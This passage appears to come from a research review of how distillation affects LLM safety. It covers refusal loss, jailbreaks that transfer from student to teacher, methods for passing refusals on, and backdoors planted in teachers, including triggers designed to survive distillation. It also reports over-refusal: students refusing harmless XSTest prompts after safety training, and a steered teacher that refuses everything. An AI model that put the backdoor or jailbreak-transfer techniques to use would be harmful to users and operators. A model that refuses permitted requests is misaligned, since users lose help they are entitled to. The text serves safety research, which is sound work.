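| Qwen 3B | Fine-tuned | 4.9 | 12.8 | 41.7 | 31.9 |
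| | Distilled | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 |

Ten of the twelve pairs differ by little more than two points, and in four of those the fine-tuned student was less safe. The two larger gaps are on HarmBench, 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma. Both shrank when the researchers replaced the forward KL with an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, or with the reverse KL alone. Llama's distilled student then came out at about 26.5% on HarmBench and Gemma's at 13.9% or 16.9%. So the distilled students in this experiment would probably have lost most of the refusals they lost even if they had been fine-tuned without distillation.

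The researchers also fine-tuned the larger Gemma model on Dolly in the chat format, and its rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. That is an increase of 34 percentage points, compared with 37 for the 2-billion-parameter model, so small size does not explain the loss either.

A plausible explanation is that the data trains the student only to answer. Over eight passes, the student sees about 91,000 examples in which the model's turn begins directly with an answer, and few if any in which it begins with a refusal. No part of the loss measures whether the student still refuses when it should. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training often adds only a shallow layer over abilities the model keeps, and that further training on unrelated tasks can remove this layer.

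### Whether the student's format is to blame

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format in which the student trains. They tested this by giving the student and teacher different formats for the same Dolly examples:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 26.7 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
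| Plain | Plain | 27.4 | 29.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain | Chat | 26.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| Chat | Plain | 28.3 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 19.6 |

A student in the chat format lost very few of its refusals when its teacher used the plain format. If the student's format were the main cause, it should have lost many whatever format the teacher used. With a plain-format teacher, Gemma's chat-format student was even slightly safer than its plain-format student. Large losses appear only when both models use the same format, nearly always the chat format. The researchers acknowledge this when they call matched chat-format distillation the primary source of the damage, but this is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on the student's format.

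The mismatched runs are also puzzling because the chat-format student with a plain-format teacher scored only 18.3% on SORRY-Bench. Half of the loss in every run came from the reference answers, and Gemma scored 53.2% in the chat format after training on those answers alone. Either the teacher's probabilities kept the student close to its original behaviour, or the student learned very little from Dolly. Instruction-following scores would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report none for the mismatched runs.

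Part of the explanation may be that the teachers had themselves been fine-tuned. An appendix describes them that way, and their scores on the instruction tests support this. The Llama teacher averaged 30.4, while the original model scored 20.2 and a version fine-tuned on Dolly in the chat format scored 30.3. The same fine-tuning took the larger Gemma model to 46.4% on SORRY-Bench, so Gemma's student may have learned from a teacher that had already lost many of its refusals. That teacher would be less clearly safe, and the student could have inherited some of its own loss from it. Distilling a control student from the original Gemma teacher would settle whether it did.

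Budathoki and colleagues tentatively recommend training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format as a remedy. But students trained this way also gained much less. Gemma's instruction-following score rose by 1.3 points instead of 7.8, and Qwen's by 1.5 instead of 6.5. Perhaps plain-format training leaves a model's behaviour in chat mostly unchanged, which would limit both the harm and the benefit.

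The researchers reject this explanation because Llama's plain-format student scored worse on HarmBench than its chat-format fine-tuned version, even though it also followed instructions less well. That argument depends on the student's 29.8% score in the table, which looks unusual. With the reverse KL, the plain-format student scored 12.6%, well below the fine-tuned version's 22.5%, and its instruction-following was unchanged. A student trained on an even mixture of the two formats scored 23.1%, lower than the 29.8% of the student that never saw the chat format.

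Tests in the plain format also suggest that some of the safety loss had moved to that format rather than disappeared. On SORRY-Bench, the original Qwen student complied with 44.9% of plain-format requests, compared with 57.7% for the student distilled in the plain format and 54.1% for the one distilled in the chat format. For Gemma, compliance rose from 19.9% in the original student to 41.0% in the one distilled in the plain format. A company that controls its own interface can put every request in the chat format, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can send it text in any format.

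Mixing the formats gives a better compromise for Gemma, though still not a good one. With half the examples in each format, its instruction-following score was 29.6, close to the full chat-format score of 30.2, and its rate on SORRY-Bench was 38.9% instead of 51.4%.

### Changes in the refusal direction

The damage also appears inside the models. Budathoki and colleagues computed each student's refusal direction before and after distillation and measured the cosine similarity between the two. After plain-format distillation it was at least 0.97 in all three families, so the direction had hardly moved. After chat-format distillation it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction also shrank, by about half for Gemma, 30% for Qwen and 9% for Llama.

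The shift is real, but its size poorly predicts how unsafe a student has become. Gemma's and Qwen's directions moved equally far, yet on SORRY-Bench Gemma's rate rose by 35 points and Qwen's by 5. Llama's direction moved least, but Llama had the biggest increase on HarmBench. The shift may also reflect something besides refusal. The harmless prompts used to measure it came from Dolly, on which the students had just trained, so a change in how a student represents familiar prompts would shift the direction even if refusal were unaffected.

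A small intervention gives better evidence that the direction still matters. When the researchers removed it from the chat-format students, Gemma's compliance on 40 harmful prompts rose from 25% to 62.5% and Qwen's from 20% to 55%, so both had kept some working refusal behaviour. Llama's compliance fell, but only because nine of its 40 answers became repetitive or drifted off topic. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students reduced their compliance to between 0% and 5%. The researchers did not try this on the chat-format students, which had more refusal behaviour to regain.

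### Full probabilities or written answers

According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found that several kinds of distillation weakened safety. Logit distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities, did more damage than sequence distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's text, with a reported difference of "+50%". This is surprising because logit distillation gives the student more information, which should help it preserve whatever safety the teacher has. The submission links the extra damage to greater uncertainty about individual tokens when the student faces safety tests, and to shifts in the meaning of the student's answers.

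The summary doesn't specify whether the 50% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, or which models produced it, so the figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Budathoki and colleagues' comparison of distillation and fine-tuning can't confirm the result, because their fine-tuned students learned from Dolly's reference answers rather than the teacher's.

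Still, the direction makes sense when all the prompts are harmless. A teacher asked about percussion instruments gives almost no probability to a refusal, so its full probabilities contain little about refusing that a student could copy directly, but a lot about how the teacher answers. Chen and colleagues' results on number lists suggest that a student can learn how the teacher answers from far fewer examples with full probabilities than with written text. A student that learns this efficiently may also move further from its own safety training. Students that share the teacher's starting parameters could be an exception, according to the subliminal learning theorem.

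In all six chat-format comparisons that Budathoki and colleagues report, students trained with the reverse KL complied slightly or substantially less often than those trained with the forward KL. The reverse KL's small penalty for dropping rare refusals seems to matter less than one might fear, because harmless prompts produce hardly any refusals for either loss to preserve.

Outsiders who copy a closed model usually have only its text output. If the submission's finding holds, their copies may therefore lose somewhat less safety per training example than those a company distils from its own model.

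### A copy of a medical model

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied a model as an outsider would. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and recorded its answers. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of these harmless exchanges. The process cost about $12.

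To test safety, Jahan and Sun wrote 50 harmful medical requests in ten categories, including self-harm, drug misuse and forged documents. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe 86% of the student's answers, 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the untuned Llama model's. They conclude that medical skill transfers to the student while safety collapses.

The classifier gave the student and teacher different labels on ten of the fifty prompts. Since the student had exactly ten more unsafe answers than the teacher, its answer must have been the unsafe one in all ten cases. Chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result, even with so few prompts. It is harder to tell whether the student lost any safety that it or its teacher had.

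The teacher was hardly safe by this measure, since two in three of its answers were unsafe. Yet it refused all but 14% of the requests, so at least 26 of its 50 answers must have counted as both a refusal and unsafe. One sample answer suggests how the two labels could overlap. When asked how to fake a heart attack to get into hospital, Meditron replied that this was possible but unethical. Some of these "refusals" may be mild warnings, and a student that imitates them would not learn to refuse firmly.

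The untuned Llama model refused 11 of the 50 requests and the student refused 3, a drop of eight, but the number of unsafe answers rose by 20. Much of the increase must therefore come from requests that the original model answered harmlessly, perhaps because its answers were vague or beside the point. After training on 25,000 medical exchanges, the student could answer more specifically, and specific answers to harmful requests are more often harmful. Some of the apparent loss of safety may thus be due to greater competence.

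The larger test fits this reading. Jahan and Sun had another model write about a hundred paraphrases of each starting prompt, and tested all three models on 5,000 of them. The student gave unsafe answers to 65.3%, the teacher to 48.9% and the untuned model to 47.7%. The gap between the student and the untuned model fell from 40 points to 18, and most of the remaining gap was in a category for dangerous specialized advice, which includes medical instructions. The prompts vary much more in wording than in subject, so they are not 5,000 independent tests.

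It is also unclear how much the student learned from Meditron in particular. Its answers to ordinary medical questions were further from the teacher's than the untuned model's were on one measure of similarity in meaning (0.42 against 0.50), but slightly closer on another measure. Experiments with less data also make a special role for the teacher seem less likely. A student trained on only 1,000 answers from one dataset already gave unsafe answers to 68% of the 50 requests. The rate was 76% with 5,000 answers and 86% with 10,000. Jahan and Sun did not fine-tune a model on human answers to the same questions, which would have shown whether any medical training has this effect.

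### Jailbreaks that student and teacher share

A student can keep refusing plain harmful requests and still inherit some of its teacher's weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how often a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They began with 20 open-weight models and more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts. To measure how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text, they took each prompt in a harmless set, listed the other prompts that each model represents most similarly to it, and calculated how much the two lists overlap.

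Pairs with very similar representations consistently shared strong jailbreaks, while less similar pairs did so only sometimes. The relationship was tighter among the largest models.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers used distillation to make models more alike. They trained three students on answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. Because they expected fine-tuning to weaken the students' safeguards, they also added refusals that each student had generated before training. The teachers never received a harmful prompt during distillation.

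The overlap between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the student then became more likely to work on the teacher, including both known jailbreaks and new ones that the researchers developed against the student.

Angell and colleagues interpret this as evidence that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text, and that a student takes on its teacher's flaws along with its representations. The experiment supports a causal role for distillation, but it has no control student distilled from an unrelated teacher. Training on 52,000 good answers from any source might make a student's jailbreaks work better against many models, including this teacher.

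The finding means that anyone with a distilled copy of a company's closed model can use it to look for weaknesses in the original without sending the original any suspicious requests. More safety training for the teacher may not remove the flaws the two models share, so Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs.

Distilling between models in the same family barely changed how similar they were, probably because they were already alike. A company's small model may therefore share many of its larger model's jailbreaks before any further distillation.

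## Experiments that try to pass on refusals

Harmless training data contains almost no refusals, so a natural remedy is to also send the teacher harmful prompts and train the student on the teacher's answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with six students, and none became clearly safer. Other methods have worked better, but many make the student refuse harmless requests or reason less well.

### Copying o1-mini's answers to harmful prompts

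The teacher was o1-mini, a reasoning model whose probabilities OpenAI does not expose, so Zhang and colleagues used sequence distillation. They sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained each student on the answers for two passes. All the students already had safety training. The test was MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, four of which also appeared in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning unintelligible or irrelevant. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. The students' rates, in per cent, were:

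| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 7.7 |

Llama-3-8B's rise was not statistically significant, and its rate averaged 12.4% over four training runs, about where it started. Its share of safe answers still fell, from 77.3% to 73.4%, because more answers were invalid. The increases for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B persisted over five runs, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6%. Qwen3-14B's increase was about 27 answers and could be noise, but the other two larger students clearly got worse, so small size does not explain the problem.

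Most of Qwen3-8B's increase came from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Swahili and Javanese were absent from the training data, and the student wrote fewer invalid answers but more unsafe ones in those two languages. As with the copied medical model, some of the apparent loss of safety may come from greater competence.

The training also reduced the students' reasoning ability. The three main students' scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell by between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points.

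### Plain refusals and boundary answers

Many of o1-mini's answers discussed the question instead of simply refusing it. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it condemned him, mentioned motorways and employment, and explained why these were inseparable from his crimes. The Gemma student also condemned him first, but then listed some of Hitler's ideas and explained why they had appealed to people. Zhang and colleagues call answers like o1-mini's "boundary" answers because they are safe but come close to harmful content.

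A language model sorted the teacher's answers into 57.2% simple refusals, 33.1% boundary answers and 9.7% that fitted neither description. Zhang and colleagues then trained the three main students on the simple refusals alone. The unsafe rates, in per cent, were:

| Student | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
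| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The choice of training answers matters, since the same teacher made Llama and Qwen less safe or safer depending on which answers they saw. But the experiment does not show that boundary answers caused the damage. The new training set also left out the "neither" category, which can include answers in which o1-mini complied with the harmful request. The new set was 43% smaller too, so the students trained less. Gemma still became 7 points less safe, so something besides the removed answers must have harmed it.

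Zhang and colleagues propose two further causes but test neither. The first is that distillation amplifies small weaknesses in the teacher. Testing this would require a comparison with other teachers. The second is that training on a narrow task makes the student forget its earlier safety training. They cite the mathematics losses as evidence of forgetting. But the losses were about as large after training on simple refusals, when Llama and Qwen became safer, so this kind of forgetting evidently does not have to make a model less safe.

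MultiJail also contains only harmful prompts, and the experiments didn't test harmless ones, so a student could get a perfect score by refusing everything. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 of its own refusals of requests for political manipulation. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. One such prompt might ask how to kill a computer process. Some of the improvement from simple refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may also have come from refusing indiscriminately.

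### Safety reasoning from a stronger model

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. One way to teach them to refuse is to train them on examples of a stronger model reasoning about whether a request is safe. SafeChain is a set of about 40,000 such examples from a larger DeepSeek model. STAR-1 has only 1,000. A larger model produced its examples by reasoning from written safety policies, and another model selected the best ones.

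In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained several students on both sets. They also tested DirectRefusal, which trains on short refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, and their own method, ThinkSafe. All figures in the table are percentages. Harmful compliance is the average over three safety benchmarks, harmless refusals are measured on XSTest, and reasoning is the average score on four mathematics and science tests. R1-Distill-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek had already distilled from its R1 reasoning model.

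| Student | Training | Harmful compliance | Harmless refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| | DirectRefusal | 30.7 | 83.6 | 40.6 |
| | SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.9 |
| | STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.7 |
| | ThinkSafe | 37.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| | DirectRefusal | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| | SafeChain | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
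| | STAR-1 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| | ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| | DirectRefusal | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| | SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| | STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| | ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

STAR-1 made all three students safer, but they refused more harmless requests, and two of them lost about 3 points in reasoning. SafeChain hardly changed refusals of harmless requests but made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe. On one benchmark, StrongREJECT, the rate at which Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests rose from 4.5% to 39.0%.

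SafeChain's method of selecting prompts may be partly responsible. It keeps a prompt only if all five of the teacher's sampled answers pass a safety filter. If the teacher answers a prompt safely half the time, the prompt has a 1 in 32 chance of being kept. The student is therefore trained on few of the prompts that the teacher has difficulty answering safely.

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced, the teacher receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Developers then remove the policy and train the student on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, distilled this behaviour from seven reasoning models into six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

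Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Learning from small teachers seriously damaged students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost 48% to 57% of its performance on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. In a test where another model repeatedly rewrote the jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student. None of the benchmarks measured refusals of harmless requests.

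Pathmanathan and Huang also found that the students' unsafe answers were closer than their safe ones to what their original models would have written. This suggests that much of the unsafe behaviour came from the original models rather than from the teacher. When they sampled eight answers and picked the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's, attack success rates fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. The students also lost about 8% of their mathematics score and 11% of their general-knowledge score. The link between unsafe answers and the original model is only a correlation, but it is strong enough to help select safer answers.

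### Refusals the student writes itself

ThinkSafe uses the student as its own teacher. A frozen copy of the student receives each harmful prompt with an added instruction that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The copy writes its reasoning and answer, and also answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Llama Guard removes unsafe answers. The student then trains on the remaining examples with the instruction removed from the prompts, so it learns to refuse without being told to.

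Lee and colleagues justify this with a result about how far training has to move the student. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the student's distribution over answers and $\alpha$ the total probability of answers that the safety filter accepts. Let $p^+$ be the student's distribution over the accepted answers alone, so that $p^+(y) = p(y)/\alpha$. For any other distribution $r$ over accepted answers,

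$$D(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The first term measures how much the student must change to stop giving unsafe answers. The second measures the additional change from learning to give safe answers in different proportions from its own.

Suppose the student complies with a harmful request with probability 0.8, gives one refusal with probability 0.15 and a differently worded refusal with probability 0.05. Any target that always refuses is then at least $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$ away from the student's current behaviour. A teacher that always writes the second refusal adds 1.39 to that distance. If the added instruction makes the student choose evenly between the two refusals, the increase is only 0.14. The formula measures only this distance, so it doesn't directly predict how much reasoning ability the student will lose.

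In the results above, ThinkSafe had the lowest harmful compliance on Qwen3-8B by a wide margin, and reasoning scores either fell by about a point at most or rose. But Llama Guard both selected the training answers and judged the safety tests, which may favour ThinkSafe.

Training a student on its own answers does not by itself make it safer. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on answers it had written without the refusal instruction, keeping a prompt only when all five sampled answers were safe, as in SafeChain. The results are scored by averaging the three harmful-compliance rates with XSTest refusals, so lower is better. The student's score worsened slightly, from 19.6 to 21.3, while ThinkSafe reached 4.5.

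How rarely ThinkSafe's students refuse harmless prompts also depends on the test. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reproduced ThinkSafe on five students, this time training all parameters instead of a small add-on. The students refused at most 5.1% of the XSTest prompts but between 7.6% and 27.0% of the harmless prompts in another benchmark, WildJailbreak. Before training, they had refused at most 0.5% of those WildJailbreak prompts.

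### Correcting the student's own answers

Fu and colleagues use "safety tax" in their title to mean the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. They argue that training on fixed answers causes part of this loss because it treats every token alike, while the first few words usually determine whether a model refuses. They compared a small Qwen model with a copy instructed to be safe, at each position in 500 of the model's answers to harmful prompts. The difference was largest in the first ten tokens and particularly large for words such as "Sure" and "Here".

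OPSA is a form of on-policy distillation. The student answers a prompt without any safety instruction. A frozen copy of the student receives the same prompt with an instruction that encourages refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. The student then trains to match the copy's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in the student's answer. Because these probabilities cover tokens the student did not choose, it can learn to refuse even when its own answer never began to.

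The researchers chose the refusal instruction from 30 candidates by measuring how often each one changed the frozen copy's answer from unsafe to safe. They also trained three models with three instructions each, and for each model the more effective instructions produced safer students.

The table lists percentages before training, after ThinkSafe, and after OPSA, in that order. Refusals of harmless requests are averaged over XSTest and WildJailbreak, and the reasoning average includes programming.

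| Student | Harmful compliance | Harmless refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.2 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

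OPSA preserved reasoning better than ThinkSafe in all five students and was safer in four. However, Qwen3-1.7B refused harmless requests more than twice as often after OPSA as after ThinkSafe.

OPSA also used full probabilities, a carefully selected instruction and a separate instruction for harmless prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training on the student's own answers. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a similar on-policy method was barely safer than ThinkSafe, scored 1.7 points higher in reasoning and took 37 hours instead of 3. They also tried keeping ThinkSafe's fixed answers but matching the original model's full probabilities on the harmless ones. This took 3.5 hours, and the student became safer than with the on-policy method and reasoned almost as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the full probabilities.

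Students trained with OPSA were particularly good at resisting jailbreaks that start the model's answer with a few compliant words. These attacks succeeded in at most 3.6% of attempts, compared with up to 14.3% after ThinkSafe. OPSA was less reliable against attacks in which another model keeps revising the prompt. In three of the five students, these attacks succeeded more often after OPSA than after ThinkSafe.

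Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, make a much smaller change to the student. They build the teacher by adding the refusal direction to the student's own activations, which makes it refuse almost everything. It even declined to say who Larry Page is. They then compare the teacher with the original model to find 50 tokens that the refusal direction makes more likely, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". Finally, the student answers 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares it with the teacher on those 50 tokens alone:

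$$L = \sum_{a \in S} p_S(a \mid c)\, \log \frac{p_S(a \mid c)}{p_T(a \mid c)},$$

where $S$ under the sum is the set of 50 tokens. Because the sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, matching the teacher does not minimize it. Each term is lowest when the student's probability is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's. The loss therefore never pushes the student to use refusal words as readily as its extreme teacher does.

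SafeSteer reduced average harmful compliance from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% on Qwen3-4B. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. All four were already fairly safe, so these results are weak evidence about students that have lost most of their refusals. General ability changed by less than one point when the models always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost 4.5 points.

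The teacher refused everything, but the students hardly picked up this behavior. They refused 1.2% to 4.0% of 805 harmless instructions, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before training. None of these instructions were designed to sound dangerous.

A poor choice of tokens can also make the trained model less safe. When the researchers selected tokens from the original model's answers instead of the steered teacher's, most were line breaks and other formatting. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on those tokens complied with 75% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, up from 1%.

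### When refusals carry over

Training a student on its own text seems to protect its reasoning, but training it on another model's text can teach it more about refusing. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each write refusals and harmless answers, then trained each model on the other's text. R1-Distill's combined safety score rose 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen's text and 8.0 points when it trained on its own. But both models lost reasoning ability when trained on the other's text. Qwen's reasoning score fell 22.6 points to well below R1-Distill's original score, so Qwen did not just drop to the level of its weaker teacher.

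Closeness to the student's own text only partly explains how much reasoning ability the student keeps. Lee and colleagues measured how predictable each training set was to Qwen3-1.7B using perplexity, which is 1 for perfectly predictable text and higher for less predictable text. ThinkSafe's answers scored 1.55 and STAR-1's scored 7.35. Yet the student trained on STAR-1 kept all its reasoning ability, perhaps because 1,000 examples were too few to change it much.

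The harmless examples in the training mix largely determine whether a student learns to refuse selectively. In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiments, adding harmless prompts with another model's answers reduced XSTest refusals to 15.2%. With the student's own answers to nearly the same prompts, the rate was 5.2%, though unsafe answers rose slightly. The student's own answers had also passed an extra check that it had complied with the prompt, so their source may not be the only reason for the improvement.

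Harmless training examples are especially effective at reducing needless refusals when they resemble the harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote harmful political prompts as harmless questions on the same subjects and added about 5,000 of these questions to the training data. On new pairs of harmful prompts and harmless rewrites, the student's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for the harmless questions, but only from 91.9% to 87.7% for the harmful prompts.

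Methods that use the student's own refusals also need a student that already refuses some harmful requests. ThinkSafe cut harmful compliance by 78% in Qwen3-8B but by only 17% in R1-Distill-1.5B, which initially complied with two-thirds of harmful requests. None of these experiments started from a base model with no safety training, which would have even fewer refusals to use and would probably need some from another model.

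## Experiments with backdoors planted in the teacher

A developer who downloads a teacher from a public website cannot easily tell whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. Distilling the teacher on clean prompts might seem to keep the backdoor out of the student, because the teacher's outputs should not contain the hidden behaviour without the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of distillation as a defence against backdoors to 2020.

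In 2021, Ge and colleagues built backdoors for image classifiers that survived distillation. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for models that classify text, for example labeling reviews as positive or negative. On one task, ordinary triggers worked on every test input in the teacher but on fewer than 20% in the students. Triggers tuned to survive distillation worked on 60% to nearly 100% of inputs, depending on the student and the task.

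Some of that success may not be inherited from the teacher. The tuned triggers were words that a classifier already associates with the attacker's chosen label, and Cheng and colleagues note that these triggers still worked when the teacher was clean. Such words can fool a student that has learned nothing from a backdoored teacher.

### Six backdoors that did not survive

De Muri and colleagues tested six published backdoors in Llama 2 models. Each backdoor made the teacher comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The researchers distilled each teacher into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. They then gave the teachers and students 300 harmful requests.

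When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of the requests, while the students complied with at most 5.7%. In three students, the trigger either did not change compliance or slightly reduced it. In the other three, it raised compliance by at most 3 percentage points, or about nine requests.

Several of the teachers had weak backdoors, including one that complied only 5 percentage points more often with the trigger than without it. The best evidence comes from the strongest backdoor, where the teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and its student with 2.0%. Without the trigger, the teacher complied with 12.7% of requests and the student with 1.3%. A general tendency to comply should transfer more easily than a backdoor, but neither transferred in this case.

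De Muri and colleagues blame the choice of triggers. These appeared in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none, so the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca contained hardly any information about them.

### A backdoor designed for distillation

The researchers then built a backdoor whose trigger was a combination of ordinary words. Each word is common in typical distillation data, but the full combination is rare. The teacher almost never shows the hidden behaviour when answering distillation prompts, although a single trigger word may make it slightly more likely. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn these slight associations, which add up when all the words appear together.

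To check this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the words. As they put the examples back, the backdoor transferred more strongly. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words, which were much more common than examples with two or three.

In the main tests, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The teacher complied with 99.0% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 3.1% when it was absent. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that students complied with after distillation on four datasets, all with a trigger designed for Alpaca.

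| Distillation data | Clean teacher, no trigger | Backdoored teacher, no trigger | Backdoored teacher, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 10 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| ShareGPT (real conversations) | 9 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 9 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 20 | 15.8 | 24.0 |

On Alpaca, the student clearly inherited a backdoor, though a much weaker one than its teacher's. On ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the trigger still had an effect, but the student with the trigger complied with harmful requests about as often as the control student did without it. On mathematics, most of the harmful compliance came from a general loss of safety behavior rather than from the backdoor.

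Without the trigger, the students of the backdoored teacher were safer than the control students. To keep the backdoor hidden, De Muri and colleagues had also trained the teacher to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Some of this extra safety evidently transferred to the students, although they trained on general instructions.

Transfer was strongest when the researchers designed triggers for three datasets at once. In that setting, the student distilled on ShareGPT complied with 59.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 6.4% without it. This gap of 53.5 points is more than half the teacher's gap of 91.3 points.

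The outcome also depends on how the student trains. For students distilled on Alpaca, the attack success rate ranged from 11% to 79% across training settings, although De Muri and colleagues call the backdoor robust to these settings. The 79% came with a high learning rate that also damaged the student. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell to 38%, from 60% at the usual learning rate, and it complied with 18% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

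### How much of the transfer was a backdoor

De Muri and colleagues repeated the experiment with other model families and with a harmless backdoor that makes the model reply in French. All these students trained on Alpaca. Each cell gives the percentage of responses with the hidden behaviour, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Teacher and student | Backdoor | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
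| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful compliance | 4.3 / 98.4 | 45.3 / 63.3 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful compliance | 3.1 / 96.3 | 5.1 / 25.3 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful compliance | 4.0 / 98.1 | 21.1 / 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Reply in French | 2.8 / 82.9 | 1.7 / 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Reply in French | 4.1 / 89.8 | 1.9 / 62.8 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Reply in French | 4.1 / 89.8 | 3.3 / 68.6 |

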